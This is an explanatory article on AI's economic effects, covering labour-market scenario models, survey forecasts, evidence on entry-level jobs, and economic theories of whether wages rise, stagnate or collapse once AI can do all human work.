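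The model divides workers into two groups, and AI affects only the tasks of those in cognitive occupations. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, so more cognitive output can't easily replace work that AI doesn't touch, such as construction. The price of that work rises, and so does demand for workers to do it.

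Displaced office workers can't move quickly to the other group of jobs. In the model, a month they spend looking for work there counts for only 17 percent as much as a month spent looking in their own group, a figure from American data on job changes. Korinek and colleagues lower it to 8 and 4 percent in the two more disruptive scenarios, partly because managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office staff, and partly because so many people would be looking at once. Pay for cognitive work also adjusts slowly, closing half the gap to its new level each year, so in the meantime firms lay off people they would have kept at a lower wage.

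### Three scenarios

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
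| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

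In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, their total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Owners of capital collect the whole gain, and their income rises by 81 percent. Workers in cognitive occupations lose 31 percent of their total pay, through lower wages and fewer jobs, while other workers together gain nearly the same amount. Unemployment among people from cognitive jobs reaches 17.9 percent. The gains would be large enough to compensate the people who lose income, but only through transfers.

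Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which all start from the same mid-2026 values and barely diverge before the end of 2027.

The wage results are the most sensitive to assumptions. If capital responds to higher returns only a third as strongly as assumed, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 percent below its path without AI instead of 10 percent above it. With unlimited capital, it ends up 30 percent above. The speed at which pay adjusts mostly affects whether cognitive workers are hurt by unemployment or by lower pay. If their wages barely moved, 24 percent of them would be unemployed, while if wages adjusted at once, unemployment would stay low but their pay would fall by 42 percent.

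Workers could also do worse in a milder boom. Korinek and colleagues combine the AI abilities of the substantial scenario with the disruption of the extreme one and a weak supply of capital. Output in 2030 is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by 4.3 percent of national output. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gains.

### What the model leaves out

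- Robots. AI affects no physical work, and the 34 percent pay rise for other occupations depends on that, because capable robots would compete for the same jobs.
- Policy, including taxes, income support and any decision to slow AI down. Local opposition to data centres is missing too.
- Catastrophes caused by AI.
- Recessions and financial crises. In a real slump, people who lost their jobs would also spend less, which could cost others theirs.
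- Most of the feedback from AI to research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Korinek also helped to write the model in which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get a research explosion, and he and his present co-authors say that their own figure is probably too low.
- Differences between workers. Everyone in a group earns the same, and people who change groups receive the new group's full wage at once. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less.

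The two groups are also very coarse. The cognitive group includes healthcare practitioners and teachers as well as programmers. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the scenarios, gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers might move into.

The same page lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. These objections are hard to settle with the model because its results follow mostly from the five assumptions about AI. The model is more useful for working out what a belief about AI implies than for choosing between beliefs.

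### What economists and the public expect

Experts were more cautious when a team led by the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about 2030 and 2050. Its study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

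Economists gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress, in which AI by 2030 completes coding jobs that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories semi-autonomously. They gave 14 percent to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that can do every task in a factory. Yet their median growth forecast, without assuming either scenario, was about 2.5 percent a year to 2050. Even in the rapid scenario it was 3.5 percent, a rate the United States last averaged over a decade in 1992–2001.

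In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute's model, growth reaches 15.4 percent even without robots. The surveyed economists put an 80 percent chance on growth between 1 and 7 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid, so even the top of their range is less than half the model's figure. They pointed to the decades that electrification and computers took to raise productivity, to shortages of power and chips, to ageing populations and to trade wars. Slow adoption could explain the gap in 2030, because the survey's scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many firms use it. It explains the gap less well in 2050, when firms would have had two more decades to adopt the robots.

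In their 2026 working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

In the rapid scenario, economists do expect large changes in employment and wealth. They expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, and they attribute about half of that drop, equal to 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expect the richest tenth of Americans to own 75 percent of the country's wealth by 2030 and 80 percent by 2050. These forecasts are the judgements of a small group with no data on such a world, and they are most useful as a record to check against what happens.

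The American public's expectations are closer to the model's middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and converted their answers into settings for the model. Among the 3,259 who answered every question, the median answers imply output 8.6 percent higher in 2030 and unemployment of 4.6 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on work that suits it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

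### How much work AI does now

Korinek and colleagues report that 18 percent of American businesses used AI in late 2025, according to the Census Bureau's regular survey. Large firms were more likely to use it, so the businesses using AI employed 32 percent of workers. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. In surveys of workers, nearly half report some use.

All of these overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if one department drafts a few emails with a chatbot. Korinek and colleagues therefore start from a lower figure. Using records of how people use Claude, they estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, and they assume that people use it for a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent is probably conservative, since the records date from late 2025 and exclude other companies' AI, and the one-tenth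 share is a rough guess.

With AI involved in only 1.4 percent of work, none of the scenarios would have produced mass unemployment by now, so the mild effects so far do little to show which is right. The scenarios differ in how fast AI use must grow. From mid-2026, the share of work done with AI would have to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 months in the substantial one and every 10 months in the extreme one. A few more rounds of a survey that measured how many tasks people do with AI, not just whether they use it, could distinguish these growth rates.

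### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already displacing people, the effect should appear first in the jobs where people use AI most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for it in records from ADP, a payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms present in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up, and divide them into fifths.

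They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

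The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer exposed young workers, since those who already had jobs did not leave or lose them any faster than others did. This fits the Anthropic Institute's model. In normal times, about 7.5 percent of cognitive workers quit into unemployment each year, while in the substantial scenario cognitive jobs shrink by about 1 percent a year. Firms could make that reduction without layoffs by leaving one in seven of the vacancies from these quits unfilled, and the people who lost out would be those looking for a first job. The model can't represent this effect on first-time job seekers because it treats everyone in a group as alike.

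The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Employment of young workers fell most in jobs where Claude's users tend to hand over whole tasks. In jobs where they tend to use it as a helper, employment was flat or rose, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the textbook knowledge of new graduates more easily than knowledge learned on the job. Pay has barely moved, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring less.

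The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Job titles were missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and they filled some in from the same workers' other records. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, but they had returned to roughly their earlier positions by November 2022.

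### Remote work and other explanations

Jobs that AI can do can often be done from home, and remote work spread shortly before ChatGPT did. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. They use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, exposure to AI predicts a fall in early-career hiring. When they account for both AI exposure and remote work, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

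Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University (2026), also found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI. A likely reason is that new staff learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so they are worth less to a firm whose experienced people work from home. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York point out on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread quickly.

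Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The table shows by how many percentage points employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations trailed growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
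| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, which conflicts with Lambert and Schindler's result. The two studies cover different periods and countries, and one counts people in jobs while the other counts new hires and job advertisements. The timing favours AI as the explanation, because the gap was still widening in 2026, several years after the shift to remote work. But firms may be slow to change whom they hire, so the timing doesn't rule out remote work.

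Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence among jobs that need no degree, which counts against education being the whole explanation. On balance, the shortage of entry-level jobs in exposed occupations looks real, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it, but the 19 percent should not be read as AI's effect.

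### Danish records

Comparing occupations can't show whether the people or firms using AI are the ones whose outcomes changed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this more directly in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) by linking survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2023 and 2024, they asked about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, at some 7,000 workplaces, whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it.

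Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, and little of that gain went into higher pay. This is stronger evidence of causation than the American payroll data, but it stops in 2024, before AI agents that complete whole tasks were in common use. It also captures effects on people who already have jobs better than effects on people whom firms never hired.

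### The labour share

Axios reports that workers' share of American income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent, a conventional round figure. Statisticians define labour income in different ways, so comparing figures from different series, such as these two, means little.

Most of the decline in the labour share came before language models were in wide use, with a fall of a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. The adoption figures also limit how much AI can have added. If AI is used in 1.4 percent of work, does half of that work alone and creates one new human task for every two it takes over, the net shift of tasks from workers to machines is about 0.35 percent, which would lower the labour share by about 0.2 points. On the extreme scenario's assumptions, with nine-tenths of that work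 automated and no new tasks, the labour share would fall by about 0.75 points.

The labour share also moves with recessions and with the profits of large companies, so a record low in one quarter is weak evidence of anything new. A sustained fall of about one percentage point a year, which the substantial scenario requires, would be stronger evidence. In that scenario, the share drops almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

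## What a human hour is worth once AI can do every job

People earn wages today partly because machines can't do everything. With AGI as Restrepo defines it, enough compute could reproduce any hour of human work. Restrepo concludes that people would still earn something, and that their pay would settle at the value of the compute their work saves. If reproducing an hour of a therapist's work took $60 of compute, the therapist could earn up to $60 an hour, however rich everyone else became.

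The result depends on competitive markets, on compute growing without limit, and on people and compute being the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is scarce too, wages could fall below the cost of staying alive.

### Essential and non-essential work

Restrepo divides work into essential ("bottleneck") and non-essential ("supplementary") work. Work is essential if output can't grow for ever unless the amount of that work also grows for ever or its price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, doing science and keeping order. Work is non-essential if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price levels off. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and academic economics, and says the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

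Machines eventually do all the essential work. Suppose nursing is essential and only people do it. As compute grows, the economy produces more of everything else with the same number of nurses, so the value of an extra hour of nursing keeps rising. The cost of a machine nurse doesn't, because the machine needs a fixed amount of compute, and compute doesn't get more expensive as it becomes more plentiful. If machine nurses cost $500 an hour, hospitals start to use them once an extra hour of nursing is worth more than that.

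Poetry readings might never be worth automating. If their price levels off at $80 an hour and a machine poet costs $200, human poets keep the work. Some jobs may therefore stay with people for good, but only because they aren't worth the compute. Restrepo thinks much of today's work could be in this group, with compute going to projects such as fusion energy or defences against asteroids. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about his paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin link the difference between the two kinds of work to satiation. The world needs only so many live concerts, but space exploration can absorb any amount of work.

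### Why output becomes a sum

Once machines do every essential task, a person's work has the same effect as extra compute. An hour of human nursing frees the compute that a machine nurse would have used, and that compute can do something else. People add the most by doing whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to reproduce. Restrepo shows that total output then approaches:

Y = A × (Q + CEU₁ × H₁ + CEU₂ × H₂ + …) + N

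- Y is total output.
- Q is the economy's stock of compute.
- H₁, H₂ and so on are the numbers of people with each skill who do the same work as machines.
- CEU₁, CEU₂ and so on are "compute-equivalent units", the compute needed to reproduce the work of one person with that skill.
- A is the output that one more unit of compute produces.
- N is the output of people whose work nobody automates. It is always less than the compute needed to replace them would produce elsewhere.

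The wage is what one more person adds to output:

wage = A × CEU

If an electrician's hour takes 1,000 units of compute to reproduce, and each unit adds 4 cents to output, the electrician earns $40 an hour. Doubling the stock of compute doubles what compute produces but leaves the electrician's wage at $40. The poets in N earn less than their compute-equivalent wage. If their pay rose above it, firms would automate their readings.

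Total pay therefore has a ceiling while output keeps growing, so the labour share tends to zero. This could take a long time. If each person counts as 10^16 operations a second, 8 billion people equal about 80,000 times the world's estimated computing capacity of 10^21. Compute would have to grow 80,000-fold for labour's maximum share of income to fall to half, and another hundredfold for it to fall to 1 percent. At 30 percent growth a year, the first step would take 43 years and the second 18. If compute doubled every seven months, as the world's AI compute has since 2022, they would take about ten years and four years. Both would be shorter if AI needed much less computing than a brain.

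Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. The graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If compute stopped growing while people were still cheaper for many essential tasks, machines would never take over those tasks, and neither the cap on wages nor the vanishing labour share would follow.

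### Cheaper AI and better technology

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Restrepo's formula implies that wages need not fall as fast once AI can do every job, because the effect depends on how evenly AI improves across tasks. If every task came to need half as much compute, reproducing the electrician's hour would take 500 units, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be $40. If only electrical work needed less compute, the electrician's pay would fall until some other task paid better.

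Wages can also rise forever in Restrepo's model if AI does research, because better technology raises what a unit of compute produces, and the wage rises with it. In the earlier example, where compute grows by 30 percent a year and output by 40 percent, technology and wages both grow by 10 percent. Labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero. Restrepo's result that wages stagnate therefore applies to an economy that adds compute but makes no other technological progress.

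### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument that people would keep good jobs is in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He points out that an investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that the secretary gives up less by doing it than the investor does.

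Compute is the scarce resource for AI. In one of Smith's examples, a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the AI as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith expects patients in a very rich society to readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

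Restrepo's cap takes effect if patients grow richer and bid the human doctor's hour up from $200 to $400. An AI appointment is then worth five times as much, or $2,000, which is what the same compute earns in engineering. Data centres start to offer appointments too, so the human doctor's pay can't rise above $400 unless compute becomes more valuable. If compute became so plentiful that a gigaflop was worth only $500, the cap would be $100.

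In David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, countries gain from trade by specialising. Restrepo replies that a very large country doesn't have to specialise. A village might weave baskets beside a huge country that makes baskets and everything else. The village still gains by selling baskets and buying other goods, but it has to sell at the country's price, which depends on the country's costs. If the country doubles in size, the villagers earn no more per basket. AI would be in the country's position, because it would have enough compute to do all the essential work itself.

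Smith responds to the objection that compute will become very cheap by arguing that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and so raises the value of its best uses without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the supply of compute grows along with demand, so the value of a unit settles at A. That value keeps rising if technology keeps improving, because better technology raises A. Continued technological progress could therefore make Smith's high wages last, but comparative advantage alone is not enough. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not their size, so it is compatible with a wage too low to buy food.

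Smith has said that many readers mistook his claim for a guarantee. In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he says good jobs are possible if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute may be such a limit, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Energy and land don't meet this condition because people need them too, so he favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of either.

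### The no-AI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers move to a zone without AI and work as everyone did before. If output is proportional to the number of workers, they produce 1 percent of pre-AI output. The AI economy loses the output they were adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. An efficient economy can't raise total output by moving people around, so this loss is at least as large as what the zone produces. The 1 percent must therefore earn at least as much as they did before AI, and the same holds for the workforce as a whole.

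The proof starts from an economy with no compute at all, so, as Thompson and colleagues objected, it doesn't show that workers would keep what they have gained from partial automation. It also covers only the total across all workers. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that wages fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks, so a specialist could lose a great deal while the total rose.

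Fradkin calls the argument for the zone ridiculous. He and Benzell point out that its founders would need timber, farmland and energy, which the AI economy might take first. Benzell adds that people need tools, and that investors may stop building computers for people if they expect a better return from robots. This can't happen in Restrepo's model, where compute is the only tool. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if output depends on other finite resources, but he thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

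### When land is scarce

Suppose land earns 10 percent of income and workers earn the rest:

output = technology × workers^0.9 × land^0.1

Machine workers that can do everything people do now multiply the workforce a thousandfold, while technology and land stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, human and machine (people = 1) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Output | 100 | about 50,100 |
| Total human wages | 90 | 45 |
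| Total land rent | 10 | about 5,010 |
| Human wages as a share of output | 90% | 0.09% |

The wage halves and land rent rises about five-hundredfold. People can't avoid this by founding a no-AI zone, because they would have to pay the new rent. Restrepo notes that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources must still rise, and in this example it goes from 100 to about 5,060. The increase helps people only if they own land or receive some of the rent.

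How far the wage falls depends on land's share of income. If that share is 5 percent, which Trammell and Korinek give as the upper limit for natural resources today, a thousandfold increase in the workforce lowers the wage by 29 percent. An increase that large is a long way off, because it would take trillions of machine workers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models.

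Whether firms can manage with less land matters even more. The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between workers and land, so land keeps its 10 percent share. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same thousandfold increase would raise output only tenfold, the wage would fall to about one ten-thousandth of its starting level, and nearly all income would go to landowners. If a new technology also made each hectare as productive as a thousand, the wage would return to its starting level, so land-saving inventions would be worth far more to workers than general ones.

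Thompson and colleagues most criticise Restrepo's model for assuming constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling people and compute doubles output. They note that production also needs materials such as rare earths, which human work can't readily replace. Restrepo's formula combines production with consumers' preferences, so the assumption has to hold for what people enjoy as well. But as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment, and some of what they want is status, which can't grow for everyone at once. These shifts could raise or lower wages, depending on how much human work the new spending requires.

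### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett argues that wages could fall in two ways. In the short run, machine workers might multiply faster than the equipment that they and people need. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. If the workforce grew tenfold while the stock of factories, roads and tools stayed the same, and that stock earned 35 percent of income, wages would fall by about 55 percent. They would recover as investors built more factories, roads and tools.

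The long-run danger comes from land and energy, which investment can't expand in the same way. In the land example, doubling technology is enough to offset a thousandfold increase in workers. Machines that do research could achieve that doubling quickly, and Barnett thinks technology could plausibly outweigh the growing scarcity for many years. He expects the offset to end because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

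Trammell and Korinek's analysis suggests that the offset could fail much sooner, because better technology also makes it profitable to build more machine workers. When land is scarce, investors keep building them until each one earns only enough to cover interest and wear. A person doing the same work then earns the same amount:

wage = price of a machine worker × (interest rate + rate of wear)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a machine worker would cost $15,000. If interest and wear together come to 20 percent of that a year, the human wage would be $3,000 a year plus the cost of the machine's electricity. Technology that makes people and machines equally more productive would not change this wage, because investors would build more machines until land became scarce enough to cancel the gain. If machine workers cost a tenth as much, the $3,000 would fall to $300. This assumes that land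 keeps a constant share of income and that the economy has had time to settle, which could take decades.

When all workers are human, starvation sets a floor under wages, because if wages fell below subsistence, people would die, labour would become scarcer, and wages would rise. Barnett points out that with AGI the floor is the cost of running a machine. A reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's 2025 essay *What about the horses* suggested figures for an extreme case, in which a person's body needs 100 watts and a better AI runs on 10. If energy were the only scarce input, an hour of human work would be worth 10 watt-hours. Eight hours would earn 80 watt-hours, while a human body uses 2,400 a day.

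Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He doesn't expect people to starve, because they could live on investments, government support or charity. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predict more confidently that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply. They published it on the website of Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work. Benzell, by contrast, gives a 70 percent chance that the average real wage will be higher a century after AGI than it is today.

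### Are people like horses?

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, and fell below two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark explains, in a passage reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Horses lost their jobs even though they still had a comparative advantage in some work.

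Horses had also benefited from earlier inventions. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how horses stayed central to the English economy for 600 years, with the number of horses per person stable or rising. Canals made horses more useful, because a horse on a towpath can move 50 times as much cargo as one pulling a cart. Anyone who predicted their decline before 1900 was wrong. The fact that technology has raised human wages for centuries is similarly weak evidence about how a machine that can do everything people do would affect them.

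Tabarrok gives several reasons why people might fare better than horses did. Engines beat horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists, so people and AI could gain by specialising. Unlike horses, people can use new technology and equipment, such as tractors. People also own the AI and may spend the proceeds on things other people make.

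His first reason is weaker than it looks. AI is also much better at some tasks than others in Restrepo's model, yet wages still can't rise above the cost of having AI do the task a person does best. These differences determine which jobs people do and can raise wages, but they don't let wages grow without limit.

The argument for rising wages is stronger if machines never become perfect substitutes for people. Economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of just under 2 between highly skilled and less skilled workers, and Tabarrok expects people and AI to differ at least as much. Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that, if land earns 10 percent of income and only machines improve, wages still rise as long as the elasticity between people and machines is below 10. At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold rise in output would raise wages nearly eightfold. But imperfect substitution means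 that no amount of compute could fully replace a person, which Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out. Thompson and colleagues think machines can't fully replace people in some work, such as professional sport, where fans want to see people struggle.

Tabarrok's worst case is a future in which robots of roughly human intelligence are fairly expensive but still replace people in many jobs, while adding little to technology or income. Commenters on his essay argued that AI also differs from past competition in how fast it can be copied. Raising a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes perhaps 20 minutes, so the supply of AI can expand into any niche where it has even a small advantage.

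Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has risen and fallen since cars arrived but has never approached zero, because people still enjoy them. Human work could survive in a similar way if buyers prefer it to work done by AI. But horses had no savings, property or votes, and their owners decided how many to keep. People's living standards after AGI will depend on their property and political rights as well as their wages.

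### When wages rise, stagnate or collapse

| What happens to wages | Conditions |
|---|---|
| They keep rising | Technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and no other input is scarce |
| They keep rising | Machines never fully replace people, even if land is scarce (with land at 10 percent of income, an elasticity below 10) |
| They rise for some time | Land is scarce, but technology improves fast enough to outweigh the growing number of machine workers |
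| They stagnate | Machines can do everything, compute grows, technology stands still, and no other input is scarce |
| They stagnate, possibly at a very low level | Land or energy keeps a constant share of income, and investors build machine workers until each only covers its cost |
| They fall, then recover | Machine workers multiply faster than factories, roads and tools |
| They fall for particular workers | AI improves most at the tasks that pay those workers best |
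| They fall for most workers | Investors move money from tools that people use to machines that work alone, and human productivity doesn't rise enough to make up for it |
| They collapse | Machine workers become very cheap while land or energy is scarce |
| They collapse | Firms can't manage with less land or energy, and neither new supply nor land-saving technology keeps up with the machines |

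## Demand for goods and services made by people

Most couples would want a person to conduct their wedding, though they may not care whether a machine baked the cake. Football fans, patients who want company as well as treatment, and buyers of hand-sewn suits also pay partly for the person involved. Economists who study AI call these human-made goods, a term that includes services and performances. If buyers insist on a person, no amount of compute can reproduce the work, so Restrepo's cap on wages would not apply.

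People would also stay scarce, because their number barely changes and each has only 24 hours in a day, while the number of machines can grow quickly. Workers could earn a large share of income because of this scarcity, depending on how readily buyers accept machine-made goods instead.

### How scarcity changes spending

Suppose buyers spend half their money on human-made goods and half on machine-made goods. Machines then produce 100 times as much, while people produce the same amount as before. Writing σ for the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods, spending divides like this:

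human spending / machine spending = (growth in machine goods)^((1 − σ) / σ)

The table shows the share of spending that goes to human-made goods.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the machine goods | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 28% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 9% | 1% |

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between machine-made goods and concerts, σ, is 0.5. A hundredfold increase in machine-made goods then makes a concert 10,000 times as expensive relative to them, because people with plenty of those goods will give up a great many for one more concert. When σ is 2, the concert becomes only ten times as expensive, and most spending goes to machine-made goods.

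Human makers' pay can rise even when their share falls. After the hundredfold increase, their income buys about 4 times as much as before if σ is 0.5, and 5.5 times as much if σ is 2. Their share falls in the second case because the whole economy grows thirtyfold.

### Imas and the relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, an essay from April 2026, Alex Imas predicts that spending and jobs will move into what he calls the relational sector, where buyers are paying partly for the human element. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on factory goods and later on services.

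The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of shifts between sectors of the economy, and changing prices about a quarter. If so, these shifts depend mainly on what people buy as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found a similar pattern in data on all household spending, with richer households spending a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

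Imas adds that this demand might be hard to satisfy because people want some things more when others want them and can't have them. In his experiments with Kristof Madarasz, the amount people would pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that a random group would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. In a second project, with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy instead of one of many, but only 21 percent more for an AI-made print. Imas thinks the increase was smaller for AI-made prints because buyers assume that AI could always make more.

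The art experiment shows that rarity adds more value to a print made by a person than to one made by AI. It doesn't show that people pay more for human art overall, because an AI print could still sell for more if buyers liked the picture better.

Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per café. But its chief executive credited ceramic cups and comfortable seats as well as handwritten notes, and of these only the notes require a person.

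Imas's relational sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and luxury goods. He estimates that such work employs nearly 50 million Americans. But many of them have these jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so the figure doesn't show how many would keep them if one could. Imas expects the relational sector to remain a substantial part of the economy, but he doesn't claim that the labour share must rise or even hold steady.

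### A mild preference that keeps the labour share high

Philip Trammell, who wrote the survey of growth theory with Korinek, takes up the labour share directly in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He starts with a simple formula for how much satisfaction a person gets:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods the person consumes, and L is the amount of human-made goods. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods can never provide more than 1. Nobody needs human-made goods, and the first one is worth only a tenth as much as the first machine-made one. Yet if L stays at 1 while machine goods multiply, the human share of spending eventually approaches 100 percent:

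| Machine goods per person (K) | Human share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 99% |

Each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, until people would rather have a little more live music than many more gadgets. The formula also makes human-made goods a luxury. When K is 5 for the average person, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human-made goods, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them.

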